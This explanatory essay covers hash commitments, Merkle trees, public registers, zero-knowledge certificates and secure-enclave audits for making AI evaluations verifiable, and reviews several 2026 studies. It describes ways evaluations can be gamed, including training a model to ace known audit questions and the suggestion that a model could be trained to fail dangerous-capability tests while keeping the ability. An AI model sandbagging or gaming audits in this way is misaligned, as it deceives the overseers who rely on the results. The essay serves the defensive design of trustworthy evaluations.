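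Hiding means the code reveals nothing about the document. A hash alone does not guarantee this, because outsiders can test their guesses. Suppose a rival knows everything in a plan except the threshold, which is a whole-number percentage, and the number of attempts per question, which is at most 20. That leaves 101 × 20 = 2,020 possible plans, and a laptop can hash them all in under a second and find the one that matches. The company can prevent this by adding a salt to the plan before hashing it. A salt is a long random string that the company keeps secret until it reveals the plan.

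The whole procedure has six steps:

1. The company writes the plan.
2. It adds a salt and computes the hash of the combined file.
3. It publishes the hash and gets an outside service to timestamp it.
4. It runs the tests.
5. It publishes the results, the plan and the salt.
6. Anyone who wants to check the plan computes the hash again and compares it with the one from step 3.

An outside service can timestamp the hash without seeing the plan. Under an internet standard called RFC 3161, a timestamping service signs the hash together with the time. OpenTimestamps, a free alternative, anchors the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, which is very hard to rewrite.

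A timestamp proves that the plan existed by a certain time, but it can't show that step 4 came after step 3.

### Committing to many items at once

A company may want to commit to 1,000 test results and later reveal only some of them. If it hashes them as one file, it has to reveal all of them before anyone can check the hash. A Merkle tree lets others check the revealed results against the original commitment without seeing the rest.

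Suppose there are four results, A, B, C and D. The company hashes each one with its own salt to produce a code. It then hashes the codes for A and B together, does the same for C and D, and hashes the two resulting codes together. It publishes only this last code, called the root. To reveal C, it publishes C with its salt, the code for D, and the joint code for A and B. A reader can use these to recompute the root and confirm that C was in the original set, but learns nothing about the other three results.

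The proof stays short because each level of the tree halves the number of codes. Revealing one of 1,000 results takes 10 extra codes, and revealing one of 10 million takes 24.

If the company might cheat, it must fix in advance which position in the tree belongs to which question. Otherwise, it could include both a pass and a fail for the same question and reveal whichever suits it. Someone else must also choose which results the company reveals.

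### What five research projects proved

AI researchers used hashes in several ways in 2026, and some of these gave outsiders much better evidence than others.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) report four studies of the prompts and settings around a language model. They froze the first plan on September 30 at 06:53:11 UTC and recorded its hash and the time in a commit, a saved change to a software repository. A reader can use the hash to check that a copy of the plan is unchanged. The commit doesn't prove when it was made, because anyone who controls a repository can set the dates in it. They registered the fourth plan with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry, but later downgraded all of that study's results from confirmatory to descriptive because they had not committed one set of hashes before the first replication run.

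*LuthorSQL* (2026), which presents a model that writes database queries, has the same weakness. Its developers kept hashed registrations in a private repository and published a table of times, which they describe as their own records, not an external timestamp. In one case, the plan came seven minutes before the first result. In another, the plan and the result entered the repository together, so even the developers' records can't show which came first.

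Liu and Tan (2026), in *TypedCSIP*, registered their test of a legal classifier with OSF on May 15. To show that they had not picked lucky random seeds, the numbers that control chance in training, they generated 18 seeds from the hash of a plan they had registered a day earlier. Anyone can run the same code and get the same seeds. This makes cherry-picking unlikely but not impossible, because they already knew the hash when they wrote the rule for turning it into seeds and could have tried several rules.

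The earlier registration also shows that Liu and Tan's first test, with nine seeds, narrowly failed the same decision rule. A single hash would not have revealed this. They then changed the method, doubled the number of seeds and passed. They disclose the failure and the changes, and the new method may well have been better. But if a useless method had a 5% chance of passing each test, it would have a nearly 10% chance of passing at least one of two independent tests.

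In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) committed the rules for one series of text-adventure games to a repository on July 9 and started the run 18 seconds later. The run's log links it to those rules by recording the exact version of the repository used, and it shows no uncommitted changes. Bronder argues that faking this order would require fabricating hours of logs. The evidence is weaker for two other runs. Bronder drafted the rules for one while its games were under way, though before reading the results, and the other's log shows uncommitted changes.

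A dishonest researcher could run the games, write rules that suit the results, commit the rules, and then run the games again to produce a genuine second log. This would be easier than fabricating logs.

| Study | Source of the plan's date | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Chen, first three plans | The researchers' own records | The plan matches the recorded hash | The date and the absence of earlier runs |
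| Liu and Tan | OSF | The plan existed by that date, and the seeds follow its rule | The absence of earlier runs |
| Bronder, main series | The repository and the run log | The log names the committed rules | The clock, the logs and the absence of earlier runs |

*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (Panossian, 2026) offers the best evidence that the plan came first. The experiment compared two ways of presenting a psychological theory to language models. Panossian first timestamped the plan using RFC 3161 and OpenTimestamps. A particular future output of the NIST Randomness Beacon, a US government service that publishes a signed random number every minute, then determined the assignment of formats. That number did not exist when the plan was timestamped, so Panossian could not have chosen a convenient assignment.

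Outsiders still can't rule out a private rehearsal with a different assignment. The assignment also depended on the plan's hash, so a cheat could have sealed many slightly different plans before the same random number was released and kept the one with the most favorable assignment. Panossian discloses three abandoned sealing attempts. The published result was a failure, with only 19 of 108 preregistered checks passed, so cheating is an unlikely explanation for it.

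### Anthropic's ledger of software flaws

No frontier developer appears to have published a hash of a safety evaluation plan before running the tests. The closest example is a ledger of security flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software. Publishing a flaw before anyone can fix it would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a hash first and the details later. The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

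According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company never removes a hash from the ledger. If it withdraws a finding, the hash and date stay, marked as withdrawn. Once the details are public, anyone can download the original record and recompute the hash. The record's listed contents don't include a salt to prevent guessing, but an outsider is very unlikely to guess a long technical description word for word.

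The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. An outsider who wants proof has to save a copy of the page or timestamp it.

Anthropic could use a similar ledger for evaluation plans. It already has the software, so cost is a weak reason not to try. Any other frontier company could build something similar.

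### Five ways to defeat a commitment

| Failure | Remedy | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Testing first and committing afterwards | Outsiders hold the questions and draw them with public randomness after the commitment | Rehearsals on similar questions |
| Committing to many plans and opening the best | A public register that counts commitments | Tests that nobody registered |
| Never opening an unfavourable plan | A duty to open every plan by a deadline | Plans withdrawn before the test |
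| Testing a different model | A published hash of the model | Outsiders can't check the hash without the model |
| Writing a vague plan | Required fields and committed scoring code | Thresholds that are clear but too lenient |

Testing before committing to a plan is the most serious problem because AI tests are easy to repeat. Vaccaro's preregistration template requires researchers to confirm that they have not started collecting data, but states that this doesn't guarantee they are telling the truth.

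A company that already has the question pool can predict its model's result even if the test questions are drawn at random after the commitment. Suppose it secretly tests its model on all 1,000 questions in the pool and the model scores 50%. The company then commits to a 60% threshold on 200 of those questions, to be chosen by a public random number. The score on those 200 has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so the model has only about a one in a thousand chance of reaching the threshold.

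The questions therefore have to be new to the company. An outside body could write the 1,000 questions and publish the root of a Merkle tree that contains them. The company would then commit to its plan and its model. A beacon number published two hours later would determine which 200 questions to use, and the company would receive only those. Neither side could pick the 200 questions to make the model look better or worse. If each draw came from the unused questions, the pool would last for five models.

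### Counting the plans

Hashes are free, so a company could commit to 20 different analyses and open only the one that gives the answer it wants. Suppose each analysis has a 5% chance of clearing a model that should fail. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one clears it is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

If a company runs five independent analyses, each with a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. With 50 analyses it is 92%. Analyses of the same data usually overlap, which lowers these figures, but a company that can also rerun the test has many more chances to get a favourable result. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier lab tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, and published the top score.

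A public register would reveal how many plans there were. The research project Ramanujan Machine keeps one for a mathematics challenge, listing each submission's hash, the submitter's name and the time to the second. One person appears on it at least twice. Without the register, readers couldn't have known this if that person had published only the better submission.

Readers also need a way to interpret the count. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) describes a protocol for auditing AI systems that do research. The protocol sets an error budget in advance, and every audit that starts uses up part of it, even if nobody finishes the audit. A company with a 5% budget and 20 planned audits could allow each one a 0.25% chance of a false clearance. The chance of at least one false clearance across all 20 would then be about 4.9%.

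The stricter error rate roughly doubles the number of trials needed to rule out a 10% success rate, from 29 to 57 if the model never succeeds. A company can reduce that number by registering fewer audits.

The register can't include tests the company runs in secret. But if outsiders hold the questions, the company has to ask for them before it can run the real test.

### Unopened plans, different models and vague wording

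A company can also publish a hash of its plan, see a bad result and never mention the plan again. To prevent this, a regulator could require companies to reveal every registered plan within, say, 90 days. If a company failed to do so, the regulator could presume that the model crossed the threshold, as it would for an omitted result. Losing the salt should not be an excuse, so the company could give an outside body a sealed copy of the plan and salt. For a weapons test, it could reveal the plan to a government institute instead of the public.

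Companies will sometimes have good reasons to abandon a plan. They could be allowed to withdraw it before the random draw, because they won't yet know how their model will do on the chosen questions. After the draw, they would have to report the result or explain why there isn't one.

Even if the plan and result are honest, the tested model may differ from the one the public uses. *safety cases we can check together 2*, a LessWrong post, complains that no outsider can confirm they are the same, whereas operating system components can have published hashes that users can check. A reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* includes questions about differences between the tested and released versions, unreported runs, and hashes of private preregistrations.

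Hashing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, would identify the version the company claims to have tested. But only someone with the weights could check the hash, and few outsiders have them. The hash also wouldn't cover other parts of the product, which can include instructions, tools and filters. A company may have a good reason to test a version without refusal training, so it should be allowed to test a different version from the one it releases, as long as it records both in the register and explains how they differ.

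Finally, a company can commit to a plan so vague that it allows any conclusion, and hashing the plan does not make it more specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to publish "key materials" from its evaluations with sensitive information removed. The developer decides which materials are key, so it could publish very little and still keep the promise.

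Required fields, like those a preregistered plan should fix, would remove some of the vagueness. A company could remove more by committing to the scoring code, as Liu and Tan did when they registered the hash of their analysis script. Code that takes a file of results and returns "above" or "below" leaves much less to interpret. Panossian went further and registered the sentences the paper could use for each outcome.

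Automatic checks can catch careless changes to a plan. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, wrote each plan's hash into the plan itself and set up software to recompute it whenever someone changed the repository. A mismatch blocks the change, but whoever controls the repository can turn the check off. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a similar check, designed to block publication without an earlier plan. Its developers never connected it and rely instead on the repository's timestamp, which they call "a record, not a gate".

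### Cryptographic certificates

A commitment proves nothing about the results, which a company could still fabricate. Cryptographic certification is meant to prevent this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a company could prove that the model behind a published commitment scores 43% on a given test, and later prove that an answer to a customer came from the same model. Outsiders could check both proofs without access to the weights, which they would need to check a hash of them.

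Luck and colleagues found a gap in this approach that exists even when the cryptography is sound. Many schemes prove how a model performs on one particular set of audit questions. If the company sees those questions before it commits to the model, it can design training data that makes the model do well on them and badly elsewhere. In one attack, the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new data of the same kind, so the certificate would have been valid but almost useless. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not detect the attack.

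They then examined nine published schemes. Three were vulnerable to this kind of attack, and three more would be vulnerable if auditors used public data, which the papers describing those schemes suggest doing. Of the three that resisted the attacks, two require checks to continue after the model's release.

These schemes certify properties such as accuracy and fairness, on which a company wants its model to score well. On tests for dangerous capabilities, a company may want a low score, and it could presumably train its model to fail the known questions while keeping the underlying ability. The company would not need to forge its training data if it could teach the model to refuse those questions.

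The remedy, as for a company that tests first, is for the auditor to use data that is independent of the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that their own template then gives a guarantee that extends beyond the audit questions. They think an audit is unlikely to be secure if it relies on known public data, or if it reuses questions after the company has learned many of them. GPQA Diamond would be a poor basis for a certificate because its questions are public.

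### Zero-knowledge proofs or secure hardware

Zero-knowledge proofs require the least trust, but they are slow for large models. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their zkLLM system could prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 200 questions with five attempts per question would take more than ten days on one machine. Frontier models are much larger, though newer proof systems may be faster.

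Secure hardware is closer to practical use. It relies on an enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip uses a built-in secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. Both the company and the evaluator check that signature before sending in the model and the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

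Trask and colleagues, half of whom work at Google, tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The auditing institute AVERI supplied private questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set. Trask and colleagues believe this is the first time that one organisation's proprietary model of this class has been tested on another's closed benchmark with both kept secret. An earlier trial in 2024 by OpenMined, a privacy software group, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of data.

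An enclave protects the parties only if the chip maker and the cloud provider don't collude against them. In the 2026 pilot, Google owned the model, provided the cloud computer and ran the service that checked the chip's signature. The evaluators also couldn't inspect all the code, because rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The pilot is good evidence that the method can be used for a real test, but an evaluator who distrusts Google would want a different cloud provider and an independent check of the signature.

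Such a test can be linked to the released product only if the enclave also signs a hash of the model's weights and the company shows that its public service uses the same weights. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues list running on multiple chips as a next step.

They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing a 2023 Nvidia post rather than their own measurements. Even if it were several times higher, it would still be far below the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs. In their experience, the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.
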